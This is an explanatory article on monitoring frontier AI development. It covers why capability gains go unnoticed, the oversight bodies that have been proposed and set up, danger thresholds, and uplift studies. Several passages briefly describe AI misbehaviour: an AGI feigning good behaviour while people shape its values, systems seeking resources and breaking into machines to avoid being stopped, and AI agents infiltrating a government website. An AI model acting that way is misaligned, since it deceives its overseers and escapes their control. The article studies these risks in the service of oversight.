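# Monitoring for dangerous AI developments, and why gains in capability are easy to miss

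## What monitoring for dangerous AI means, and what makes a gain easy to miss

Monitoring for dangerous AI developments means tracking how people build AI systems and what those systems can do, so that someone able to respond learns of a hazard in time. Governments, research institutes and AI companies all do some of it. A monitoring regime consists of the organizations that do the monitoring, the rules that require companies to give them information, the methods for interpreting that information, and the channels for warning people who can act. Public health agencies have similar arrangements for epidemics, but they already know how to recognize diseases such as influenza, while several of the things AI monitors look for have little or no precedent.

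### Basic terms

A model is the program at the core of a modern AI system. It consists of a very large set of numbers and rules for computing with them, and it turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. During training, a computer adjusts those numbers a little at a time, over an enormous quantity of examples and practice tasks, until the outputs score better on a measure the developer has chosen. Nobody programs the model's abilities by hand, so the developer has to find out afterwards what it can do. Inference is running a trained model on a task. A single answer costs far less than training, but a user can pay for more inference, by letting the model work longer or make many attempts, and often gets better results.

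A system's capability is what it can do when someone uses it well, even if no one has yet made it do so. A capability test, or evaluation, is a set of tasks for estimating whether a system has a particular ability. Elicitation means drawing out the full ability with better prompts, tools such as a web browser, further training or more running time. A model that fails a chemistry problem on a single attempt may solve it with a search engine and twenty tries.

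Frontier developers are the companies that train some of the most capable AI models. They often use a new model inside the company before releasing it to the public, which is called internal deployment. Some have also published danger thresholds, which are levels of capability at which they say stronger safeguards or a halt should follow.

### What the monitors watch for

One worry is that a model could help someone develop biological or chemical weapons. Making a pathogen or a nerve agent takes knowledge that few people have, and much of it is practical, such as why a procedure failed and what to try next. A model that could help a determined amateur solve these problems would increase the number of people able to attempt an attack. Testers have difficulty separating advice that moves someone closer to a weapon from facts found in any good library.

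Large-scale hacking is a worry partly because software attacks spread fast. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) survey early proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of domains. They note that the Slammer worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. An earlier worm, Code Red, took fourteen hours to infect about 359,000 machines. Neither worm needed AI. The supply of people skilled enough to find the flaws and write the code limits such attacks, and a sufficiently capable model would remove that limit.

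AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. Automating AI research harms nobody directly, but Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* raises the concern that AI capabilities may outpace both safety research and a company's own deliberation about what it is building.

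Such automation can seem unthreatening for a long time because most of the acceleration comes at the end, when the last human tasks disappear. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that if people still do half of the work, development runs at most twice as fast as before. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If the machines' part takes no time at all, the speed-up is one divided by the human share, so a human share of one per cent gives a speed-up of a hundred. Sotala and Yampolskiy put the increase from half to one per cent at ninety-nine times, but the simple formula gives fifty.

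The last danger is loss of control, in which a system pursues a course that its operators did not intend and cannot stop. The system need not be hostile. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, whose reasoning the same survey sets out, argue that staying in operation and acquiring resources are useful for almost any goal, so a system with a harmless-sounding aim may still break into other machines to achieve it. In *AI Systems of Concern*, Matteucci, Avin and colleagues (2023) use the label "Property X" for the traits behind this danger, which include agent-like behaviour, long-range planning and strategic awareness. They locate the danger in systems that have a great deal of Property X and are also highly capable. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is very good at that task but has almost no Property X.

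### Observe, interpret, warn, act

Any monitoring regime has to complete four steps, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose a company lends a new model to a government testing institute a month before release. The testers build ten practice networks based on a regional hospital's systems and let the model try to break in. It gets into seven, compared with one for the company's previous model. At this point the institute has completed only the first step, observation.

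Interpretation is harder, because seven out of ten means nothing by itself. The testers also need to know whether the practice networks had the defences of a real hospital, whether an expert had to steer the model, what it could do with ten times the running time, and whether the result passes the company's own danger threshold. If the testers conclude that a person of ordinary skill could use the model against real hospitals, they have to warn people with the authority to act, in terms those people can use. Here, those people are the company's head of security and an official in the health ministry. Even a correct report fails as a warning if nobody reads it until after the release. Action, in this case, means that the company postpones the release and trains the model to refuse such requests, while the hospitals' software suppliers get some weeks to repair the flaws.

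Matteucci and colleagues propose that regulators split the early part of this work into two steps. Regulators first use indicators to find highly capable systems within their jurisdiction, and only those systems are then evaluated for Property X. This avoids having to examine every program in a country, but any system the indicators miss won't be evaluated.

The detection lag is the time between a dangerous development and its discovery by someone able to respond. It starts when the ability appears, which may be well before testing begins. If the company's engineers in the example had already used the model internally for three months, the lag would be at least three months, however quickly the institute did its tests.

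### Three ways to miss a gain

An inconspicuous gain is an increase in capability that is missed by the people who should respond to it. They can miss it at different points, and the remedy depends on where they miss it.

Sometimes outsiders cannot see a gain in capability. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and uses it to write code for the next one, but doesn't release it until June. Until then, every public test measures the older model. The developer need not intend to deceive anyone; it may have no duty to tell anyone about the new model, or may tell them late.

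Even testers with full access can miss a gain, sometimes because their tests cannot measure beyond a certain level. Enrico Fermi's team faced a similar limit when it brought the first nuclear reactor to a self-sustaining reaction. According to an eyewitness account in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, the neutron counters could not cope with the rising intensity, so the physicists switched to a chart recorder and repeatedly changed its scale. If last year's model already answered a tester's hardest question, the tester has no comparable way to measure further improvement and will report no change.

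A test can also miss an ability because of weak elicitation, meaning that the testers did not try hard enough to draw the ability out. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, remarks that a civil engineer need not know exactly what weight a bridge will bear, so long as the engineer can show that it bears at least 30 tons. Passing a capability test likewise shows the least a model can do, but for a dangerous ability the public needs to know the most it can do, and a failed test may not show that. The system itself could in principle add to the problem. Sotala and Yampolskiy raise the possibility of an AGI with the wrong goals that pretends to behave correctly for as long as people are shaping its values.

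Sometimes people see a gain but do not recognise what it means. The Soviet satellite Sputnik is an example from outside AI. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts that before the launch in 1957 the average American knew of Soviet scientific advances but remained complacent about American superiority. The launch shocked Americans into taking those advances seriously, and by 1959 the annual budget of the US National Science Foundation had tripled.

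An expected turning point in AI can be ambiguous when it arrives. For decades science fiction treated a machine's claim to have feelings as an unmistakable turning point. *The Lemoine Effect*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that the real systems that made this claim had learned to mimic human writing, so their words probably settled very little. The essay describes the result as "a dull reddish-brown line" instead of the expected bright red one. This example concerns moral status rather than dangerous ability, but a monitor who waits for an unmistakable sign of danger could also get an ambiguous one.

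In his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008), Yudkowsky puts much of the blame on the observer. He writes that by far the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. He argues that people who hear "intelligence" tend to picture a clever professor instead of the general ability that separates humans from mice, so they underrate what an artificial version might do. He imagines somebody carelessly building a catastrophic system because they believe it is too weak to hurt anyone.

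According to the chapter, early humans gave the rest of the animal world "no hint" that they would one day drive tanks. Humans had poor claws, teeth and armour, the assets that counted among other species, so an observer who measured those would have found nothing to report. Monitors can likewise miss a danger because they are measuring the wrong things, even if they are attentive.

### The early dispute over detection

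People were debating whether outsiders could detect an AI project well before the current generation of models. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that the legal scholar John McGinnis and the economist James Miller thought AGI much easier to develop unnoticed than nuclear weapons, because it needs much less infrastructure. Miller concluded that if every nation can pursue AGI in secret, most may end up breaking a treaty that they would all prefer to see kept. He saw the same pressure among corporations, where each developer reasons that if it does not take a risk, somebody else might take it first.

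In 2012, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt raised a different objection. They argued that no clear division exists between ordinary "narrow" AI and AGI, and that attempts to establish criteria had failed. On this view, an inspector could find the right building and still have no rule for deciding whether anything in it was forbidden. The review boards that other writers were proposing for AGI research would have had the same problem. Goertzel and Pitt thought regulation might have to wait for an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that showed everyone AGI was possible, though nobody has agreed on what would count as one. Human-level AI might then arrive before negotiators could conclude a treaty.

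Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that cutting-edge research tends to require major investments, which even fairly modest surveillance might plausibly detect. This is a fair answer to McGinnis and Miller if a dangerous system needs that much money, but the same survey gives a reason to doubt that it does. It cites estimates of the human brain's computing capacity that range from 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, from the roboticist Hans Moravec, to around 10<sup>17</sup>, from Bostrom. In November 2012 the fastest supercomputer reached 10<sup>16</sup> floating-point operations per second and the five-hundredth fastest reached 10<sup>13</sup>. The two units do not convert reliably, but if anything like Moravec's figure is right, sufficient hardware already existed and only the software was missing. A small group that found the software could have rented the machines by the hour.

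The reply also doesn't address Goertzel and Pitt's point. Spending shows that a project exists and roughly how big it is, but not whether its product is dangerous. Eleven years after Goertzel and Pitt, Matteucci and colleagues concede that Property X has no consensus definition and that nobody can yet measure it directly. They still believe that experts would largely agree when rating particular systems, and that a vague criterion is good enough to start making policy.

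As an illustration, they rate Gato, a Google DeepMind system that could play games, caption images and move a robot arm, as high. They rate ChatGPT as low to medium because, they say, it had no agency and did no strategic planning. These may have been reasonable descriptions of both programs at the time, but a regulator who relied on the scale alone would have watched Gato more closely than ChatGPT.

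## The bodies proposed and set up to watch AI development

To rate AI systems by how dangerous they look, somebody needs the authority to examine them. Since 2004, lawyers, computer scientists and security specialists have proposed bodies to do this, and governments have set up a few. These bodies differ most in what information they receive and what they can order others to do.

### Boards that would approve or forbid research

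The American judge Richard Posner made an early proposal in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), a book about disasters that could end advanced civilization. As Sotala and Yampolskiy summarize it, a new law would require scientists working in dangerous areas to submit their projects to a federal catastrophic risks assessment board, which would forbid any project it thought created an undue risk to human survival. AI was not Posner's main concern. In *The Big One*, a review of the book, Parson (2007) names asteroid impacts and a catastrophic chain reaction among the four dangers the book examines. Posner thought dedicated work on AGI could wait while people gathered more information about it.

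*Risky Business*, a January 2005 review in Slate, describes Posner's companion proposal for a "science court" of experts to review dangerous government research, and accuses him of an addiction to rule by experts. The charge is only partly fair, because although Posner wanted specialists to decide, he writes in the chapter *How to reduce the catastrophic risks* that society cannot leave the necessary measures to scientists, and that law and the social sciences have a crucial part to play.

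The board would review research plans before the work began. This works when the plan states the hazard, as a proposal to alter a particular virus does. A plan to train an AI model specifies the amount of computing power and the kind of data but not the abilities that will result, so the board could approve it in good faith and never learn what the model can do.

Yampolskiy and Fox (2014), in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, applied a similar idea to AI alone. They proposed research review boards staffed by AI experts with training in the ethical questions that advanced AI raises. A board would decide whether each research proposal concerned narrow AI, such as software for sorting mail or checking spelling, or might lead to AGI. Narrow projects could go ahead. The others could face measures ranging from supervision and funding limits to a partial or complete ban.

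Their model was the institutional review board, which has overseen medical and social research at universities since the 1970s. They concede that such boards have little formal power, but argue that the boards have still regulated experiments successfully. They also cite the Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on rules for recombinant DNA and prohibited some experiments, such as cloning pathogens. Scientists have largely followed those rules, even though breaking them could bring a competitive advantage.

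Both precedents depend on researchers being able to tell in advance which experiments are dangerous. Goertzel and Pitt doubted that anyone could do this for AI, and the field's later history supports them. A proposal to train a program to predict the next word of a text would have looked much more like spellchecking than like AGI, yet language models began that way. Universities also have authority over their researchers that a review board would not have over a private company unless a law provided it.

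Yampolskiy and Fox suggested that experts could also vet the questions people put to a confined AI, and allow only those whose answers a human could check without the system's help. They thought this would reduce the risk from systems below human level, but that a more intelligent system could outwit the reviewers.

In *Minimizing global catastrophic and existential risks from emerging technologies*, Wilson (2013) argued for an international treaty covering bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. A country that regulates alone may lose the work to another country. The American physicist Richard Seed, who wanted to be the first person to clone a human, threatened to do it in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it.

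Under the treaty, a body of scientists, lawyers, government officials and civil society representatives would receive mandatory reports from states and from the industries developing these technologies. It would decide whether the evidence about a technology justified what Sotala and Yampolskiy call a "reasonable level of concern". If so, every member state would have to regulate the technology or suspend work on it, and the developers might have to rebut the concern before they continued. The body could require permits, impose laboratory safety rules or ban the technology entirely. Member states could overrule it by vote.

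The threshold is deliberately low because nobody can run a trial of a global catastrophe or reliably estimate its probability. Even if the odds were unknowable, the experts could demand inexpensive precautions against the worst case, such as a failsafe in any superintelligent AI that controls weapons.

The history of the Biological Weapons Convention suggests that such a treaty would be hard to conclude. Governments spent seven years negotiating an inspection system for the convention. In 2001 the United States withdrew from the talks, citing doubts about effectiveness, harm to its biodefence research and costs to its biotechnology industry. The next administration also opposed the system, arguing that a state could easily disguise weapons work as legitimate research and that the technology was becoming harder to monitor. A government with a large AI industry could raise the same objections.

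### Designs for gathering information

Later proposals focus less on forbidding research and more on tracking AI development. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) point out that governments manage the economy with regular figures on inflation, but learn about AI by occasionally convening experts. Whittlestone and Clark consider this too slow.

Under the scheme, officials would first ask government departments what they need to know, such as how well a type of system performs or how quickly companies are adopting it. The officials would then look for an existing measure or pay researchers to devise one. Repeating the measurement turns it into monitoring, because analysts can then see changes from earlier results. They can also compare trends. If AI for attacking computer systems were developing much faster than AI for defending them, a government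 could act to correct the balance. Universities and companies might do some of the work, but officials would set the objectives and the government would keep the data and tools.

Whittlestone and Clark illustrate the idea with facial recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that commercial systems from IBM, Microsoft and other companies performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. The following year NIST, the US standards agency, tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and also found significant disparities. A government could run tests like these continuously rather than rely on occasional audits.

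A footnote in the proposal limits governments to examining what is commercially available, with no more access than an ordinary customer. Whittlestone and Clark had some reason to think this sufficient. The AI technologies then affecting society had been in research and development for well over a decade, and researchers published much of their work openly, so an attentive government could have anticipated them. The argument is weaker for models that developers use internally before release, because a monitor with a customer's access would first see them on the day of release.

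Coordinated disclosure, designed in 2024, is meant to get information about dual-use capabilities out of AI companies earlier. These are abilities that could seriously threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, but that may also have defensive uses. The design borrows from software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the manufacturer privately and allows time for a fix before publishing.

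The process starts with a finder, who may work for the developer, for a government or independently. The finder reports the evidence to a coordinator, a clearing house inside the US government. Its staff sort the reports by seriousness and urgency and pass the important ones to a group of defenders, led by the agency responsible for that kind of danger. For example, if a developer discovered before release that its model could break into the control systems of waterworks, the agency could use the same model to find the weak points, and the operators could repair them before the ability became public.

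The design assumes that somebody can recognise a dangerous ability, so a gain that the tests miss is never reported. It also needs a clear definition of what to report. If the definition is vague, companies that fear penalties for failing to report may send in everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while others may keep quiet because they are unsure that the law protects them. The designers wanted Congress to strengthen the reporting duty under a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

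Even when a report reaches the right office, the people who read it may not understand its significance. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes to address this with an AI Threat Fusion Center, where people with high security clearances from AI companies and intelligence agencies would analyse their information together. The companies see how people use their models but lack the intelligence to tell which threats are real. The agencies have some of that intelligence but cannot see what happens inside the models.

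For example, a company might notice several accounts asking about the same obscure step in growing a virus and send the center a report with the personal details removed. Analysts there might match it with secret intelligence that a foreign laboratory is stuck at that step. The company could then block the accounts and adjust its filters, the government could investigate the laboratory, and testers could add the step to a classified test for the next model.

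Hersman would give chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats priority over hacking. Organizations already have channels for sharing information about cyber attacks, which are common, but government and industry have no established channel for biological attacks, which are rare and involve highly sensitive intelligence. She cites a benchmark on which models in 2025 outperformed 94% of expert virologists, but notes that it measures knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. A company with no intelligence about real weapons programmes has little basis for judging how much such a score matters.

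In *After Mythos*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommends that intelligence gathering also cover foreign developers. It estimates that China's AI industry is about seven to eight months behind the American frontier and calls for sustained intelligence collection on that gap as the basis for early warning.

The fusion center could plausibly help with capability gains that people see but do not understand, at least where the danger comes from a hostile user. It would help less with a company that automates its own research or a model that escapes its operators' control, since neither case involves a suspicious customer.

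### What exists in late 2026

Several existing bodies also collect information without the power to compel anyone to provide it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has spent three years testing and researching advanced models in partnership with industry. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute warns that progress has outpaced several risk management practices, and that dangers now emerge earlier, during development. In the same statement, dated 12 October, the institute says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It hopes to work out good practice with them, which could later inform formal standards.

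*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British arrangements. They include the lack of statutory powers to obtain access to models, independent verification of companies' safety claims, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop. In practice, UK AISI can test a model before release only if the developer agrees to provide access.

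The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also depends on cooperation. Hersman groups it with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, as a body that can alert the authorities through voluntary information sharing and unclassified tests. She argues that existing structures lack the legal authority, secure computers and staff with security clearances needed to handle secret intelligence. The British statement of October lists the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence" as a partner, which appears to be CAISI under a new name.

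The European Union's monitor is the AI Office, part of the European Commission, which has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. The Act lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules mainly cover models that companies put on the European market, so they may not apply to one that a developer keeps for its own use.

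On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Days later Trump chose Jay Clayton to head a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). The United States also announced a channel with China for AI incidents, which Axios covered in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel is useful only if one government notices an incident and decides to tell the other.

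Australia's government plans to go further. On 10 November it announced that it would require frontier AI companies by law to adopt safety and security protections, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and quickly report incidents to the government. A new regulator would enforce the rules with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply the technical expertise. The government has not published a draft law or said which companies the rules would cover or when they would start.

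An American plan from the same month, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would add the common scale of danger that the other arrangements lack. NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to publish hazard levels, with required safeguards for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test the levels against real incidents. Independent examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards, and companies that hid known risks would face legal consequences.

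The plan bases its levels on how the United States classifies nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle pathogens. Inspectors of those sites usually know what material is inside. An AI model would need a level before anyone fully understood its abilities, so the level assigned would depend on the quality of the tests.

The table compares the main designs and institutions.

| Body | Information it receives | What it can order | Who decides |
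|---|---|---|---|
| Federal catastrophic risks board (proposed 2004) | Plans for research in dangerous areas | A ban on the project | The board |
| Treaty body of experts (proposed 2013) | Mandatory reports from states and industry | Permits, safety rules or bans in all member states | The experts, unless member states outvote them |
| AI research review boards (proposed 2014) | Research proposals | Supervision, funding limits, partial or complete bans | AI experts with training in ethics |
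| Continuous government measurement (proposed 2021) | Published research and products on sale | Nothing; it informs policy | Officials and existing regulators |
| Coordinated disclosure (proposed 2024) | Reports from developers, governments and independent researchers | Nothing; the coordinator passes reports on | The agency leading on each danger |
| AI Threat Fusion Center (proposed 2026) | Company reports of suspicious use, plus secret intelligence | Nothing specified | Companies and agencies, each for its own part |
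| UK AISI | Models that developers agree to share | Nothing | The developer |
| CAISI | Voluntary disclosures and unclassified tests | Nothing through these voluntary arrangements | The developer, or another part of government |
| EU AI Office | Documents and model access that it can demand | Changes, restriction or withdrawal, backed by fines | The European Commission |
| White House accord | Findings of internal controls and an external auditor | Nothing enforceable in law | The company |
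| US–China channel | Incidents that either government chooses to raise | Nothing | The two governments |
| Australian regulator (planned 2026) | Incident notices and independent evaluations | Penalties | The regulator, with technical advice from the institute |
| Hazard scale with examiners (proposed 2026) | What examiners see inside companies | Safeguards for each hazard level | Federal agencies set the levels |

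### Dependence on the companies

A monitoring body that relies on developers for its information tends to learn what they choose to show it. Brundage et al. (2026) find that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. The Australian announcement followed a case of this kind, in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) infiltrated a government health website. The government called the disclosure of the incident inadequate, according to Piper Alderman. A review made 18 recommendations, including that the government consider requiring such incidents to be reported within a fixed time.

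A legal duty to report would give a company a reason to disclose gains in capability and give officials a right to ask about them. It would help most with gains that a company knows about and outsiders do not. It would do little about an ability that the company's own tests have missed, because a company can report only what its staff have noticed, and officials can ask only about things they have some reason to suspect.

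Some proposals add sources of information that management does not control. Coordinated disclosure accepts reports from independent researchers, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists whistleblower protection among its ten gaps. Wilson wanted scientists to have a professional duty to report dangerous conduct by colleagues and superiors, much as American lawyers do under bar association rules. He thought scientists were poorly placed to assess their own work because profit, ambition and rivalry can sway them without their noticing.

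Developers' goodwill still matters under any of these rules. Sotala and Yampolskiy observe that regulation may fail if developers follow only its letter while privately considering it a nuisance and the danger exaggerated. An engineer who thinks a rule is pointless is unlikely to volunteer the odd result it was meant to catch.

### Surveillance and liberty

Sotala and Yampolskiy survey early proposals to have AI systems analyse data from mass surveillance and wiretapping, so that nobody anywhere could develop a more advanced AI in secret. They call large-scale surveillance ethically problematic and doubt that the public would accept it solely to reduce the risk from AGI.

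Proponents suggested ways to protect secrets and privacy. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, suggested that machine inspectors could have unlimited access to a state's secrets if they could report only treaty violations. Another writer, Walker, proposed cameras that would automatically delete people's images and transmit only signs of danger, such as a bomb. Sotala and Yampolskiy think Walker's idea is unworkable because researchers have repeatedly identified individuals in supposedly anonymous data. A weakness of Shulman's idea is that every government would have to trust the inspectors' software.

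A society needs more surveillance the easier it is for someone to build a dangerous system in secret. As long as only a few companies can train the most capable models, a government can concentrate on those companies, and testing a model intrudes on few people's privacy.

The objection is stronger against schemes that monitor users. The fusion center would send intelligence agencies reports about people's conversations with AI systems, and a student's questions about viruses may look much like the early stages of a weapons project. Hersman asks for strong civil liberty protections and for sensitive details to be removed from the reports. But this data is also hard to make anonymous, and an investigator will sometimes need the user's name. One possible safeguard would be to require a court order before anyone reveals it, though that would take time.

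### Misuse and capture

Some critics see the agency itself as the greatest danger. A libertarian review of Posner's book in Mises Daily argues that the state is the greatest danger to human life, and objects that his remedy for every catastrophe is to give it more power. The argument has some force for AI, because an agency that learns first which models can break into computer networks might choose to use that ability rather than warn the public. Officials can also use their powers badly without any such aim. Hersman describes the way the US government suspended two Anthropic models in June 2026 as seemingly punitive and arbitrary, and reports that trust between the two sides was low afterwards.

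Capture is the opposite danger, in which the companies come to control the agency. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that lobbying strongly affects legislation, and that established interest groups would stand to gain from speeding AGI up or slowing it down. Companies are already helping to shape the rules. Khan (2026) recounts in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation on 2 June 2026, one day after a White House executive order on advanced AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders the same week.

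Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has also proposed legislation that would, among other things, place evaluators inside AI companies, modeled on bank supervision. In Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*, Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity firm, responds that American developers are losing ground to cheaper Chinese rivals and want protection through "barriers which they will define". The alleged motive is a good reason not to let the companies write the standards that the evaluators apply, but it would not make embedded evaluators a bad idea.

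Companies would still have influence if there were no public agency. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did not develop their own ability to measure AI, private firms would most likely fund measurement schemes that served narrow commercial interests. Officials would then rely on figures the industry had paid for.

A common safeguard is to divide the work. The Australian plan separates the people who assess a model from those who impose penalties, so a company would have to win over both. The coordinator in the disclosure scheme passes reports on but cannot shut anything down. Wilson would let member states overrule the experts, and would give civil society seats on the body because deciding how much risk is acceptable takes more than technical knowledge. This partly answers the complaint in Slate that only political negotiation can settle differences over risk.

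Each division adds people who have to understand a warning before anyone acts on it, and a vote among governments could take months. Wilson proposes a public comment period before major decisions, except urgent ones, which leaves the experts to judge what is urgent.

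## How capability tests produce a warning, and when they fail to

Most of these bodies depend on capability tests, whether they run the tests themselves or read results that companies send them. A score becomes a warning only if someone has decided which scores would be alarming. To do this, AI companies describe a harm they fear, state how capable a model would have to be to cause it, choose tasks that should reveal such a model, and then judge what the scores mean. They can miss a dangerous ability at any of these stages.

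### Writing a danger threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two danger thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (OpenAI's term for AI research automation). It says a High capability "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while a Critical one "could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm".

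AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches the threshold if it can provide "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices "that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". A novice is "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", and the assistance is measured against "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021".

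"Counterfactual" means that the threshold counts only help beyond what the person could have found anyway, so a model that repeats a textbook does not reach it. The comparison also uses a fixed date. If OpenAI instead compared each new model with the tools people had the year before, every model might add only a little, and none would ever cross the threshold however much they added together. The word "known" limits the threshold to existing weapons and pathogens, so helping someone invent a new one would have to fall under another threshold.

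OpenAI's framework sets no numerical threshold for "meaningful" help, and AI Lab Watch notes that it does not discuss the tests in detail. OpenAI's staff therefore have to decide which tests count and how much help is too much, and they can do so after seeing the results.

The High threshold for AI self-improvement also concerns the model's effect on people. A model reaches it if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Testing either threshold properly means comparing people who have the model with people who don't. The Critical threshold for cybersecurity concerns what the model can do by itself. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and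 carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. Testers can check for this by giving the model a practice target. A limit on training compute would be easier to check than any of these thresholds, but compute only contributes to capability and is not itself a dangerous ability.

### Testing the biology threshold

Nobody can test the biology threshold directly, because that would mean asking novices to make a weapon. Testers use substitutes, and the cheapest is a set of exam questions for the model. These cover facts and short problems. Experts usually write them in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice a wrong answer.

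Another substitute is to give the questions to people. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology problems on a computer, some with AI models and some with only the internet. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that appears to be an odds ratio, and the accuracies differ by a factor of about 3.5. On one coding task, the average score was 0.778 with AI and 0.167 without. The only exception was a test of long written answers about virology, where the two groups did about equally well.

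Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied the question in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

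The exercise stood in for reverse genetics, which means making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants had to grow cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus of a type used in gene therapy. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

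Four people with AI (5.2%) completed this core sequence, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The experiment was too small to establish that AI gave no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. With only nine successes in total, the luck of two or three participants could change the result. At the success rate they observed, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only 36% of the time, and a tripling 73% of the time.

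After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence, in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62. This is good evidence that models of mid-2025 did not make the average novice five or ten times as likely to succeed, but it does not rule out a doubling.

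The AI group also showed signs of partial progress. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Across the tasks, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Someone making a weapon would not have to stop after eight weeks, so getting further in that time could matter even if few people finished.

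Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. They tested particular models, used by novices with four hours of training in using them, and newer models and specialised biology tools had appeared by the time they published in February 2026. However, they also provided the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

The trial fits the wording of OpenAI's threshold fairly well, since an internet without AI is close to the tools of 2021. But we can't tell from it whether the models had crossed the threshold, because even if everybody agreed on the figure of 1.4, OpenAI's framework doesn't specify whether an improvement of that size is "meaningful".

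### Rare abilities

A model that can do something dangerous may do it only occasionally. Suppose each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%, so a tester who stops after ten will more likely than not report that the model lacks the ability. With sixty attempts, the chance of missing it falls to about 5%, and a user who can try a thousand times will almost certainly succeed at least once.

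A model can fail every attempt in a test and still be able to succeed occasionally. After *n* failures and no successes, a tester can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand therefore takes about three thousand failed attempts. That is practical for short questions, but much less so for a hacking exercise in which each attempt runs for a day.

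But repetition doesn't always help the user. A model with an average score of 5% might solve one problem in twenty every time and never solve the others, however many times the user tries. The user also has to recognise a success. A hacker finds out quickly whether an attack program works, but a novice in a laboratory may need a week to learn that an instruction was wrong. In the biology trial, models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials. Participants with AI made their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

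In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to estimate what a small test would miss. They point out that tests typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while released models process billions a day. Some harmful answers may therefore first appear after release, even if users ask the same kinds of questions as the testers did.

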